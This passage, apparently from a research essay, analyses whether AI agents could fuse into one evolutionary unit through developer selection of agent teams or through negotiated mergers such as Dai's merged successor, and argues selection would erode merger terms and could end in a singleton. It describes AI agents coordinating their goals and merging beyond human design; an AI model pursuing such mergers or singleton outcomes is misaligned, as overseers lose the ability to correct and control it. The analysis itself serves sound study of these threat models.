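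The nearest exception is a team of agents that developers copy as a package, together with its instructions and division of labour. A developer who keeps the most successful teams, varies them and discards the rest is doing much the same as Rogers and McConnell did with their yellow communities. After enough rounds, the agents' instructions might suit each other so closely that none would work well alone. Selection would then have united the agents, but the union would still be domesticated, and the developer could take it apart.

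### Why partnerships with people are weak evidence

Even if people and AI became one evolutionary individual, that would be little evidence about whether two AI agents would merge. A person and an AI can each supply what the other lacks, and neither can turn into the other, so they would have to remain distinct parts, like a nucleus and a mitochondrion. Two AI agents may have similar abilities and differ only in their goals. They could replace themselves with one program, which no pair of organisms can do.

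Selection also does not inherently preserve the terms of a merger. Dai's successor is supposed to keep giving each side's goals the agreed weight. But suppose many merged agents are competing, and half have lost one side's goals and multiply 1% faster per round as a result. After 500 rounds, they would outnumber the agents that kept both sides' goals by about 145 to one. An agreement could survive this only if something, such as exact copying and regular checks, kept variants that break it from arising or spreading.

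Selection and agreement could still work together. If Dai is right that AIs with separable goals would outcompete the others, selection would determine which agents were left to make agreements, although each merger would still be a choice. But each merger would also leave fewer competitors, and if the process ended in a singleton, selection could act only on the singleton's own copies.
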